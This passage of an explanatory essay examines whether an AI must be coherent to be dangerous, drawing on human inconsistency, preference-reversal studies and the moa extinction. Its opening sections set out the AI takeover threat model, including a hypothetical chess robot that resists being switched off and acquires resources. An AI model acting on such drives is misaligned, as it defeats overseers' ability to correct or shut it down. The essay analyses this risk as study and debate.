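# Incoherent yet powerful humans as evidence on whether AI coherence matters

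## What is the argument from incoherent but powerful humans?

The argument from incoherent but powerful humans uses people as evidence about how coherent an AI must be to do serious harm. An agent is coherent to the degree that its choices and actions fit together in pursuit of its goals. Individual people change their minds, break their resolutions and want incompatible things, yet humanity has reshaped the planet and displaced many other species. Some people who think about the dangers of AI infer that a machine needs no single-minded purpose to be dangerous, since humans have none. Others infer from human incoherence that intelligent machines will also be incoherent, and so safer than is often feared.

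### The older case for AI danger

The human example bears on an older argument. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully unless its designers take great care. His lecture on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot that plays chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more games, so it has a reason to resist. More energy, matter and computing time would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who loses them. The argument doesn't depend on chess, since Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarks that these drives apply to any system trying to accomplish something.

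In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the reasoning into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a machine's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will pursue them. Together, the theses suggest that a very capable system with the wrong goal would compete with humans for the resources they need to live.

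But a system can have a reason to acquire resources and still not acquire them. Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system can push towards an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to bring it about. Only a utility maximiser takes them all. Such an agent always chooses whichever action scores best, given its beliefs, on one fixed scale of value. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for goal-seeking systems that fall short of this standard, and she counts thermostats and people among them. She imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of if-then reflexes. It would have no tendency to look for strange new ways to make the house tidy, and no pressure to become more of a maximiser.

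Omohundro's argument for coherence starts with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up any better off by his own standards. Other agents can exploit such a preference through a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the inconsistent agent but leave it with less than it started with. Omohundro thought that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them if the repair didn't take too many resources.

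How far that pressure goes is unclear. Bostrom himself notes that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it expects to meet no shrewd bookmakers or refuses to bet, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Grace adds that attempted fixes can fail. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, and prefer oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it notices a problem between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such failures are less common than successful fixes. The older case therefore relies on a forecast that capable systems will end up coherent, and that forecast could be wrong. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists the idea that AI will have a single, coherent, narrow goal among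 the "hidden assumptions" of the pessimistic argument, and he thinks that experience with actual models has gone against it.

### Four senses of coherence

The forecast is harder to judge because people use "coherence" in at least four senses, which need to be separated.

Choice consistency means that an agent's choices could all come from one stable ranking of the options. A diner who chooses soup over salad, salad over pasta and then pasta over soup fails this test, because no ranking fits all three choices. Consistency across situations means behaving the same way when the setting changes. A manager who is patient with customers but shouts at her children lacks it. Persistence means holding to a goal over time, despite delay and distraction. Someone who starts Spanish lessons in September and is still attending in March shows it. Internal coordination is the degree to which an agent's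 parts, such as a person's drives, work with rather than against each other. A man who saves for a house and then spends the savings on dinners to impress his friends has two drives that cancel each other out.

Ordinary people have some of these properties without the others. A novelist may work on one book for ten years but be unable to choose from a menu the same way twice, which is persistence without choice consistency. An enthusiast may rank all his options by a clear goal this month, then want something quite different next month. A smoker who argues with himself over every cigarette, whether at home, at work or on holiday, is consistent across situations, but his desires are badly coordinated in all of them. A diplomat who is blunt with her staff and smooth with foreign ministers may be serving a single aim throughout, so a change of manner between settings does not by itself show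 that an agent lacks a stable goal.

This matters for the older case because its arguments cover different senses of coherence. The story of the circling traveller concerns choice consistency. It does not show that an agent with a consistent ranking today will keep the same ranking next year. Bostrom gives a separate argument for persistence, under the name "goal-content integrity". He argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to protect the goal from change. He concedes that people often let their goals drift, sometimes knowingly. For example, someone who doesn't much like children now may decide to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake later.

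Writers on the subject often combine several senses of coherence. The pseudonymous DragonGod, in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), defines strong coherence as having final goals that never change and acting to maximise one fixed utility function. This definition covers both persistence and choice consistency. DragonGod then denies that humans or any other animals are strongly coherent, arguing that their values are influences that vary with context, which concerns consistency across situations. One commenter on the post prefers to think of growing coherence as the parts of an agent ceasing to interfere with one another, which is internal coordination. A person could consistently agree with DragonGod about humans and with the commenter about machines.

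A further measure has entered the debate more recently and belongs to none of the four senses. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same task to an AI model many times and split its errors into two parts: bias, where the model tends towards the same wrong result, and variance, where its results scatter. They write

error = bias² + variance

and define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means that the errors are all alike, and a score of 1 that they are all scattered. Since this is a share of the error and not an amount, a model that goes wrong once in a thousand attempts, at random, would score close to 1. Few people would call such a model incoherent in the everyday sense.

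### The human argument, step by step

Grace compresses the human argument into a remark: people may not be far along the road to utility maximisation, but they are already near enough "to be alarming". Spelled out, the reasoning goes something like this:

1. People are incoherent, in that they fall well short of pursuing one fixed goal consistently.
2. Humans nevertheless hold great power over their surroundings and over other species.
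3. They have used this power in ways that did great harm to other creatures, largely as a side effect of pursuing ordinary ends.
4. An AI system could match or exceed the abilities that gave humans their power while being no more coherent than they are.
5. Therefore an AI system could gain great power, and do great harm, without being more coherent than humans.

Premise 1 is too vague to support a conclusion unless it specifies a sense of coherence. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people choose inconsistently. But draining a marsh or conquering a province takes persistence, and people may be rather good at that. If they are, the human case shows that great power is compatible with inconsistent choices, but leaves open whether it is compatible with poor persistence.

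Premise 4 extends the argument from people to machines, and it is the least supported step. A person's power depends only partly on their abilities. Grace observes that it also depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or recognise them as a citizen, and humans may not do these things for AI systems. An incoherent machine as clever as a person might therefore be much less powerful than a person, though it might be more powerful if it can be copied easily or thinks much faster.

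*AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post, also uses these facts about people to object to Omohundro's prediction that intelligent systems will become rational maximisers. According to the post, humans do not maximise expected utility and do not often try to become more rational. Financial traders may come closest to maximising, but only at work. A commenter protested that Omohundro had never claimed that humans maximise money. That is fair, but the traders were only an illustration, and the objection does not undermine the post's main point that intelligence has not so far made people into maximisers. This is a reason to doubt that intelligent systems will become coherent, but not a reason to think that incoherent systems are harmless. Premises 2 and 3 are a reason to think they are not.

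### Three conclusions of different strength

People who cite the human case may be drawing any of three conclusions. The weakest is that an incoherent agent can be powerful. A stronger one is that modest coherence is enough for an agent to cause a catastrophe. The strongest is that further coherence would add no danger, which would make work on whether AI systems are becoming more coherent irrelevant.

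A single example is enough to show that an incoherent agent can be powerful, and humans seem to be one. That claim rules out any argument of the form "this system is inconsistent, therefore it cannot be powerful", but very little else.

An example of power is not enough to support the claim about catastrophe. The species that humans displaced could not pass laws, organise a defence or switch their rivals off, but an AI system would face opponents who can do all three. As Grace says, it is an empirical question how much goal-directedness it takes to cause disaster, and nobody has answered it. Amodei argues more cautiously for a related worry. He says that trained models develop many odd behaviours, some of which will be coherent, focused and persistent, and some of which will be destructive. He thinks the risk is real, but he does not think disaster is inevitable or even probable.

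The human case does not show that further coherence would add no danger, because we have no species with human abilities and greater coherence to compare with our own. The little theory available suggests that it would add danger. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, suggested in a 2023 essay that the capability an agent applies to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies half of it would score 5, while an agent with a capability of 100 that applies only a fifth would score 20. The second agent is less coherent but four times as effective, and if it applied four fifths of its capability instead, its score would rise to 80. The numbers are invented and the formula is crude, but it implies that a capable agent can be dangerous with modest coherence and would be more dangerous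 with more.

### Three readings of the human case

People interpret the human case in three broad ways. On the sufficiency reading, humans show that modest coherence is enough for great power and great harm. If so, it would be a mistake to wait for AI systems to become single-minded before worrying about them.

On the scaffolding reading, humans are powerful because culture, institutions and reflection supply the coherence that individuals lack, so human power does not rest on incoherent individuals. Scaffolding here means anything outside the individual mind that makes a person's conduct more coherent, such as writing, rules, deadlines and other people. An AI system without it might be clever and still achieve nothing.

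On the hot-mess reading, human inconsistency is a sign that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and so less likely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly. The name comes from Sohl-Dickstein, who called humans a "hot mess" and supported the idea with a small survey of colleagues' opinions. Hägele and colleagues tested the idea in AI models. They expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than plots, although model size had mixed effects on coherence in their experiments.

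These readings can overlap. Someone could accept that human power depends on scaffolding and still be alarmed because AI systems can use the same scaffolding. Grace is close to this position. She credits human success mainly to shared knowledge and coordination, and she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at both. Sohl-Dickstein allows that more intelligent agents may be both less coherent and more effective, which is much of what the sufficiency reading requires.

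### Who are the "humans"?

In premise 1 of the numbered argument, "people" means individuals, who break their resolutions and have circular preferences, but in premise 2 "humans" means the species, or perhaps its states and companies. The conclusion follows only if both premises are about the same thing.

If the premises are about individual humans, premise 1 is true but premise 2 is doubtful. Grace compares a stone-age genius, who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American of this century, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American can do more, but not because of a better mind. Even a president's power consists largely of other people's willingness to carry out instructions.

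If the premises concern organisations, premise 2 looks much safer, since large companies and states do things far beyond any individual, but premise 1 becomes doubtful. An organisation may be more coherent than its members, and Sohl-Dickstein himself wonders whether internal rules let it direct many people towards one goal better than any of them could alone. Organisations also complicate the older case. Grace rewrites that case with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and finds that most of it still reads well: corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from human welfare, and corporations have more power than any person. Yet few people expect corporations to end humanity. Corporations may be too dependent on their human members, not clever enough or not coherent enough to do so, but then anyone making the case about AI has to explain why AI systems would differ in that respect.

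Both premises seem true of humanity as a species. It has no agreed goal and spends much of its effort on internal conflict, so it is poorly coordinated, and it clearly has power over other species. But a species is a poor analogy for a single AI system and a better one for a large population of them, such as the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei describes, in which millions of copies of one model work separately or together. For such a population, the main question is how well the copies coordinate, and evidence that one person picks inconsistently from a menu does little to answer it.

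Humanity has also started building machines that may be more coherent than their makers, which no individual could do alone. A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* grants that agents whose values shift with context might never choose to become maximisers, but argues that they could still build one. DragonGod replies that nobody currently knows how to design a competent maximiser, because developers get capable systems by training them, not by specifying them. The commenter thinks this may change, and that the weakly coherent AI systems humans train may be the ones to work out how.

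## How inconsistent are people?

Most of the evidence that individuals are incoherent concerns two of the four senses. Economists and decision psychologists have tested whether people's choices are consistent, and personality psychologists have tested whether their behavior is consistent across situations. Both groups found a good deal of inconsistency and then argued for decades about how to interpret it.

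### Consistency in what people buy

An economist can see what a shopper buys and what else she could have afforded, but not how she ranks her options. If she buys one basket of goods when another is cheaper, and she always prefers more to less, she must rank the first basket above the second. If she buys the second basket at different prices, when the first is cheaper, no single ranking can explain both choices.

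Take a shopper who buys only tea and rice. On Monday tea costs 1 per unit and rice costs 2, and she buys 2 units of tea and 4 of rice. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 units of tea and 2 of rice.

| Day | Prices (tea, rice) | Cost of basket (2,4) | Cost of basket (4,2) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1,2) | 10 | 8 | (2,4) |
| Tuesday | (2,1) | 8 | 10 | (4,2) |

Each day she turns down a basket costing 8 and buys one costing 10. Monday's purchase implies that she ranks (2,4) above (4,2), and Tuesday's implies the reverse, so no single ranking fits both.

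The critical cost efficiency index, which the economist Sydney Afriat proposed in the early 1970s, measures how bad such a conflict is. *Relaxed Optimization* (2020) places it first in a line of indices, many of which give the largest share of income that a person could keep while their choices become consistent. The calculation multiplies the shopper's spending each day by a fraction, and counts her as having rejected the other basket only if it cost less than the reduced sum. At a fraction of 0.9, the reduced sum is 9 and the other basket cost 8, so the conflict remains. At 0.8, the reduced sum is 8, so the other basket was no cheaper on either day and the conflict disappears. Any fraction above 0.8 brings it back, so her index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. This shopper behaves roughly as if she were wasting up to a fifth of her money by her own standards.

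The score depends on the test as well as the person. If prices stay fixed and only the shopper's income rises, she can't contradict herself in this way, because the cheaper basket on one day is cheaper every day. A demanding test needs prices that shift a lot, which is why some laboratory experiments give each person 50 budgets on a screen. *GARP for Kids*, named after the generalised axiom of revealed preference that these tests check, also finds conflicts between baskets that were never offered together. Suppose a child picks basket *a* over basket *d*, and *d* holds more than basket *b*. That choice ranks *a* above *b*. If the child also picks *b* over basket *c*, and *c* holds more than *a*, the second choice ranks *b* above *a*, which contradicts the first.

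The index can also miss a conflict altogether. Suppose our shopper had bought 4 of tea and 3 of rice on Tuesday. At Tuesday's prices (4,3) costs 11 and (2,4) costs 8, so she ranked (4,3) higher. On Monday both baskets cost 10 and she bought (2,4), so she ranked (4,3) no higher than (2,4). These choices conflict, but the slightest reduction in Monday's budget makes (4,3) unaffordable and removes the conflict, so the index is 1. Murphy and Banerjee (2015) found that such cases made up most of the violations in three of the four studies they reviewed.

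A score of 1 doesn't imply good sense either. A man who spends every spare penny on lottery tickets, whatever they cost, is perfectly consistent. The index measures only how consistent people's choices are, though economists have since studied whether people with higher scores are also wealthier.

### Preference reversals

People also contradict themselves when prices stay the same and only the question changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet separately.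 Someone with a single ranking of the bets should put the higher price on the one they chose.

Many students chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the long shot. The percentages below are calculated from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report for their three experiments.

| Students | Price named | Stakes | Safer-bet choices later contradicted | Long-shot choices later contradicted |
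|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real money | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students contradicted themselves on every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. These ratings were as high when they later reversed their preference as when they didn't, so indifference is a poor explanation for the reversals. The second experiment is weaker evidence than the other two, because utility theory (which assumes that people choose by a fixed scale of value) permits some reversals when people name buying prices.

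Carelessness is another possible explanation, and Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it algebraically. Suppose each student has a true preference, with probability p of favouring the safer bet, and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, either when choosing or when pricing. The four observed proportions (which bet students chose, and which they priced higher) then determine p(1 − p). The data implied values between 0.27 and 0.32, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is 0.5. Even if p were 0.5, random mistakes should produce both kinds of reversal equally often, but one kind was far more common.

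Their explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. To price a bet, a person starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 varied pairs of bets, supports this. When the long shot's possible loss was larger relative to the safer bet's, students were more likely to choose the safer bet, but there was no such effect on prices. When the long shot's prize was larger, students put a higher price on it, but this did not affect which bet they chose.

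The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed reasons an economist might dismiss the effect, such as weak incentives, indifference and confusion about the task, and designed experiments to remove them. The reversals persisted, and were even more frequent when the students played for real money, though that comparison depends on how one counts reversals. Collins and James (2015) likewise describe the phenomenon as robust to these changes in method, but note that Cox and Grether later made it less common. It also isn't limited to students. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

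These experiments measure whether people's choices are consistent, and they show a common and predictable failure. It is less clear whether the failure does much harm. In the third experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 students and urged them to resolve their contradictions. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after seeing how a money pump could exploit them, and two refused to change. One student explained that he used two different models, neither of them really accurate, but that they were "sound enough" for betting. Lichtenstein and Slovic were sympathetic, because a rough method saves effort and may lead to outcomes not much worse than the best ones if nobody has arranged the world to exploit it.

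### Circular preferences

Preference reversals depend on asking two kinds of question. A more basic failure would be to go in circles, like Omohundro's traveller, when every question is a plain choice between two things. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such circles. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
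| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed the chances only as black sectors on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected some people to ignore these small differences and take the bigger prize, choosing *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and so on. But the difference in chances between *a* and *e* is easy to see, and the same people might choose *e* over *a* for its better chance.

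Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. He counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight had circular preferences, and for five of them the result was statistically significant. The first student chose *a* over *b* 75 per cent of the time, *b* over *c* 85 per cent, *c* over *d* 80 per cent and *d* over *e* 85 per cent, but *a* over *e* only 15 per cent. The students were almost certain that their preferences were not circular.

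Tversky wanted to know whether anyone would reliably have circular preferences, so he picked people and gambles likely to show them. He did not claim that human preferences are circular in general, but Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that later writers have made far too much of his result.

Their objection begins with an academic who lets a student pick two possible meeting places and then chooses the one nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes with the day. Over many meetings she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Her preferences are circular by Tversky's standard, even though every choice follows an orderly ranking.

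Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test. Suppose a person has an orderly ranking at every moment, though not always the same one. Whenever they rank x above y and y above z, they must also rank x above z. If P(x,y) is the proportion of the time that they choose x over y, it follows that

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

The academic passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Someone who chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time, y over z 90 per cent of the time and x over z only 70 per cent of the time fails, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, even though those choices meet Tversky's standard.

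When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the new test to Tversky's eight students, only one failed it by a statistically significant margin. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. One student failed significantly on both cash sets, and the other 17 passed on all three sets. The test was not especially lenient, since it caught about 77 per cent of 1,000 simulated choosers who broke the rule.

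Regenwetter and colleagues defend people only against the charge of having circular preferences. They argue that a person's ranking itself changes from one choice to the next, not that people make random errors around a fixed ranking. The academic with three rankings therefore still lacks choice consistency, as do most of the students.

Even the narrower claim remains in dispute. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares the method with a rival and points out that it assumes people draw a ranking at random for every choice. On the other hand, *Risky decision making* lists several attempts to repeat Tversky's study that did not find his pattern. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) makes the most thorough case for circular preferences, reanalysing Tversky's data and four later experiments with the same gambles. Three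 of those experiments tested everyone who took part instead of selecting people likely to show circular preferences. In these, 20 of the 77 participants made choices that fitted a circular model well, even under the stricter test that Regenwetter and colleagues favour. In the 2011 replication, however, this was true of only one participant in 18.

Ranyard and colleagues also tried to predict who would choose in circles, using other choices by the same people. Across four of the experiments, 19 of the 29 people they expected to choose in circles did so, compared with 4 of the 31 they did not. Random fluctuation would be harder to predict. A reasonable estimate is that about a quarter of people have circular preferences over gambles designed to bring them out. We don't know how often people have such preferences over jobs, houses or allies, but the laboratory evidence gives little reason to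 think they are the norm.

### One person in many settings

Gambles reveal little about whether people behave the same way in different parts of their lives. The classic evidence on that comes from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought no one was watching. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) describes tests in classrooms, at games, at parties and at home. A child could change answers while marking his own paper, exaggerate his score in an athletic contest, or pocket a coin.

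Whether a child cheated on one kind of test was only a weak guide to whether they cheated on another. The correlations between different kinds of test averaged only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means that conduct on one test is no guide to conduct on another and 1 means that the children rank in exactly the same order on both. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty in children is less a unified trait than a set of specific habits learned in particular situations.

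Forty years later Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that this inconsistency was not limited to honesty. He reviewed studies of many traits and found that correlations between behaviour in different situations, or between personality tests and behaviour, rarely rose much above 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation between people. A questionnaire about how outgoing a student is would therefore be a weak guide to whether she will speak up in tomorrow's seminar.

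In *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), Seymour Epstein replied that Mischel had been looking at single acts, and that a single act is a poor measure. Epstein had students record their feelings and conduct every day for several weeks. One day predicted another poorly, but the average over many odd-numbered days correlated highly with the average over the even-numbered ones.

A standard formula from the theory of mental testing shows why. If single acts correlate at r, and each reflects the same underlying tendency along with unrelated influences, then two averages of n acts each should correlate at

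nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If single acts correlate at r = 0.2, averages of five acts correlate at 0.56 and averages of 20 acts at 0.83. Mischel's low figure and Epstein's high one can therefore describe the same people. Unrelated influences outweigh a person's tendency in any one act, but they mostly cancel out in an average of 20.

But the formula does not specify which acts to average. If a boy is always tidy at school and never tidy at home, a count of his tidy acts in both places will be very stable from month to month, even though he is not at all consistent across the two situations. Mischel and Philip Peake raised this objection in the early 1980s, and it is a good one. Epstein's results show that people's habits last, but they are only partial evidence that the habits carry over from one setting to another.

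Correlations are also limited because they compare people with each other and do not measure how much any one person varies. William Fleeson measured that variation in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001). Several times a day for two to three weeks, participants reported how they had just been behaving, such as how talkative or hard-working they had been. The typical person displayed nearly every level of every trait, so even quiet people were sometimes talkative. Yet each person's average and the amount they varied were both almost perfectly stable. People whose sociability varied a lot tended to respond more strongly to their surroundings.

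On this evidence, single acts are hard to predict from a person's character, while averages over many acts are much easier. Some of the unpredictability may not be incoherence. Hartshorne and May classed both copying answers and stealing coins as dishonesty, but a child who copies answers and would never take a coin may be following his own rule that copying is trivial and theft is serious.

### From single acts to long projects

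None of these studies measured persistence or internal coordination. A stable average isn't persistence, since a person can be reliably talkative for years without pursuing any goal. People often fail to carry out their own plans, but that is a different kind of evidence from a circular choice between gambles. The first premise of the human argument is that people fall well short of pursuing one fixed goal consistently. The evidence supports this premise strongly for choice consistency, and fairly well for consistency across situations if the premise concerns single acts.

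The difference between single acts and averages matters because power usually comes from many acts. A settler clearing a forest might, on any given day, make one unit of progress with probability 0.6 and lose one unit, through neglect or a change of mind, with probability 0.4. Someone who watched him for a day could hardly tell what he was trying to do. After 1,000 such days, his expected progress is 200 units with a standard deviation of about 31, so he is almost certain to be well ahead. This calculation assumes that the days are independent and that a bad day's loss is no larger than a good day's gain. It would not apply to guarding a prisoner, where a single lapse can undo years of attention.

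## How did such inconsistent creatures displace other species?

Driving a species to extinction usually takes longer than a human lifetime, so one person usually can't pursue that goal from start to finish. People have still done it many times. In the best-dated case, Polynesian settlers in New Zealand and their descendants wiped out the moa, a group of large flightless birds, within about two centuries.

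### The moa

Nine species of moa, ranging from about 12 to 250 kilograms, lived in New Zealand when people arrived, and they don't seem to have been dying out already. Some researchers had argued that volcanic eruptions or disease made the population collapse before anyone hunted it. Allentoft, Heller and colleagues tested this in *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization*, using DNA from 281 moa of four species. Most of these birds lived in the 4,000 years before the extinction. A collapsing population tends to lose genetic variety, and the researchers found no loss in any of the four species. All the bones came from one small district of the South Island, so the result is less certain elsewhere.

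Archaeologists used to think that people and moa had lived side by side for about 600 years. In *Rapid extinction of the moas*, Holdaway and Jacomb (2000) argued for a much shorter period, using a model that tracks a population by age group. As Rose (2000) explains in *No Moa*, they started with 158,000 moa and made the hunting lighter than it really was by assuming that people ate no eggs and only birds over a year old. With 100 settlers and no loss of habitat, the moa died out within 160 years. With 200 settlers and some loss of habitat, it took 50 years. Rose cautions that a model can match the evidence and still be wrong. Adding eggs, rats and dogs would speed up the extinction, perhaps beyond what the archaeological record allows.

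Later studies dated the settlement and the extinction more precisely. Mount Tarawera erupted in about 1314 and left a layer of ash, and the earliest signs of people lie just above it. Holdaway and a larger team used this layer in a 2014 study, described in Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa*, and concluded that the moa were gone within 120 years of the settlers' arrival. Perry, Wheeler and colleagues (2014), in *A high-precision chronology for the rapid extinction of New Zealand moa*, dated the arrival of people from the rats that came with them. According to Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014), they used 60 radiocarbon dates on rat droppings and rat-gnawed seeds. For the moa, they kept the most precise of 653 radiocarbon dates. They concluded that people settled in the mid-13th century and that the last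 moa died between 1420 and 1470, most likely in the early 1440s. The two teams disagree mainly about when people arrived.

Very few people did this. Holdaway's team estimated from the genes of present-day Māori that about 400 people founded the population, then simulated its growth to roughly 100,000 in the mid-18th century. The simulation gave a population of about 1,500 at the height of the hunting, or about one person per 100 square kilometres, according to Science News.

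So few hunters were enough because moa bred slowly. Living birds reach full size within a year or so, but growth rings in moa bones show that moa took much longer. As The Independent's *Solved* explains, once people began killing moa, the birds could not replace their breeding adults fast enough. Perry and colleagues assumed 58,000 moa at the start, and 100 settlers whose numbers grew by 1 per cent a year. If each person killed five birds a year, or about one every ten weeks, the moa would have died out within 200 years. In the first year the settlers would have killed 500 moa, less than 1 per cent of the total. After 150 years there would have been about 445 people, killing about 2,200 birds a year from a much smaller population.

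Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, in *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence of human arrival?*, simulated six of the species and also found that light hunting was enough to wipe them out. They estimate that people took 4 to 6 per cent of the birds and 2.5 to 12 per cent of the eggs each year. If the moa could add 2 per cent a year to their numbers and hunters took 6 per cent, the population would shrink by 4 per cent a year, and 58,000 birds would become about 130 after 150 years. The growth rate in this example is invented, but the moa would eventually die out at any growth rate below the hunting rate.

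Sean Tomlinson and colleagues think the moa would have survived only if the settlers had taken no more than 1 per cent of the birds a year and left at least half of New Zealand unhunted. In the University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand's iconic moa* (2025), Tomlinson calls this extremely difficult, given the settlers' social structures and their reliance on wild food. Every settlement would have had to agree to a hunting ban on that scale and keep to it for generations.

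More internal coordination might therefore have saved the moa and benefited the hunters too. *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* links the loss of easy prey to increased warfare and the building of fortified villages, and suggests that food remained limited for centuries. Poor coordination seems to have caused part of the harm in this case.

### Extinction without a plan

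People could hunt the moa to extinction without wanting it gone. Researchers know little about what the hunters thought, although *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* looks for clues in the ancestral sayings of the Māori. But hunger is enough to explain the hunting, since moa were good to eat. A single hunt required only some persistence and skills that earlier generations had passed down.

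Moa hunting also continued across generations without a long-term plan. Holdaway's team estimated that the extinction on the South Island took about four human generations. People got hungry every day, so they kept hunting even though nobody had extinction as a goal.

Haast's eagle, the moa's only other predator, also disappeared. Mongabay (2014) reports the theory that it died out quickly because people had eaten its prey. If so, the settlers destroyed a second kind of animal without needing to hunt it.

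People escaped the eagle's fate because they could eat other things. Rose notes that remains at later sites point to a diet of fish, shellfish and plants. A predator that depends on one kind of prey goes hungry when that prey becomes scarce, which may give the prey time to recover. The settlers could live on fish and still kill any moa they came across. Their willingness to switch foods probably made them more dangerous to moa, even though it might look like a lack of commitment to hunting the birds.

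### The loss of large animals worldwide

New Zealand was one of the last places people reached, and its losses were not unusual. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates that bird extinctions peaked in about 1300, at roughly 80 times the normal rate, as people first settled Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. The pigs, dogs and rats they brought added to the harm. On the continents, the losses began much earlier. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 recent species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Few small animals died out in the same period.

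The main rival explanation is climate, since many of these animals vanished during or after the last ice age. In Australia, a long drying trend may have killed off species before people arrived. In North America, the extinctions coincided with both severe climate change and human arrival, so timing alone can't separate the two causes. Sceptics also point out that archaeologists have found few sites where people killed these animals.

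Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared the two explanations. They listed 177 species of mammal weighing at least 10 kilograms that died out, either everywhere or on a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. For each of 229 countries and regions, they calculated the share of its large mammal species that had died out. They then checked how closely that share followed human history and how closely it followed changes in temperature and rainfall since the coldest part of the ice age.

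Their simple measure of human history separated sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved, from places that earlier humans such as Neanderthals had reached, and from places where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. This measure alone accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in losses, while the best combination of climate measures accounted for 20 per cent. No part of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13 per cent of its large mammals, whereas Uruguay lost 78 per cent. Climate can't easily explain that contrast, because South America and sub-Saharan Africa went through similar climate changes.

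Sandom and colleagues found a link between extinctions and temperature only in the regions that earlier humans had reached, mainly in Eurasia. They suggest that cold had kept those humans out of the north, leaving refuges for large animals until *Homo sapiens* arrived. This pattern is evidence against the idea that a changing climate weakened the animals and hunters then wiped them out, because climate should then have mattered most in the Americas and Australia, where hunters were new.

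A correlation of this kind can't show whether people did the damage with spears, by burning forests or in some other way. Svenning and colleagues also considered more local evidence and found little support for any major effect of climate, but they accept that the question remains controversial, and Svenning also co-wrote the 2014 study. The evidence that people were responsible is overwhelming for New Zealand and strong, though less direct, for the continents. New Zealand alone is enough to show that inconsistent creatures can displace other species.

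### People and livestock today

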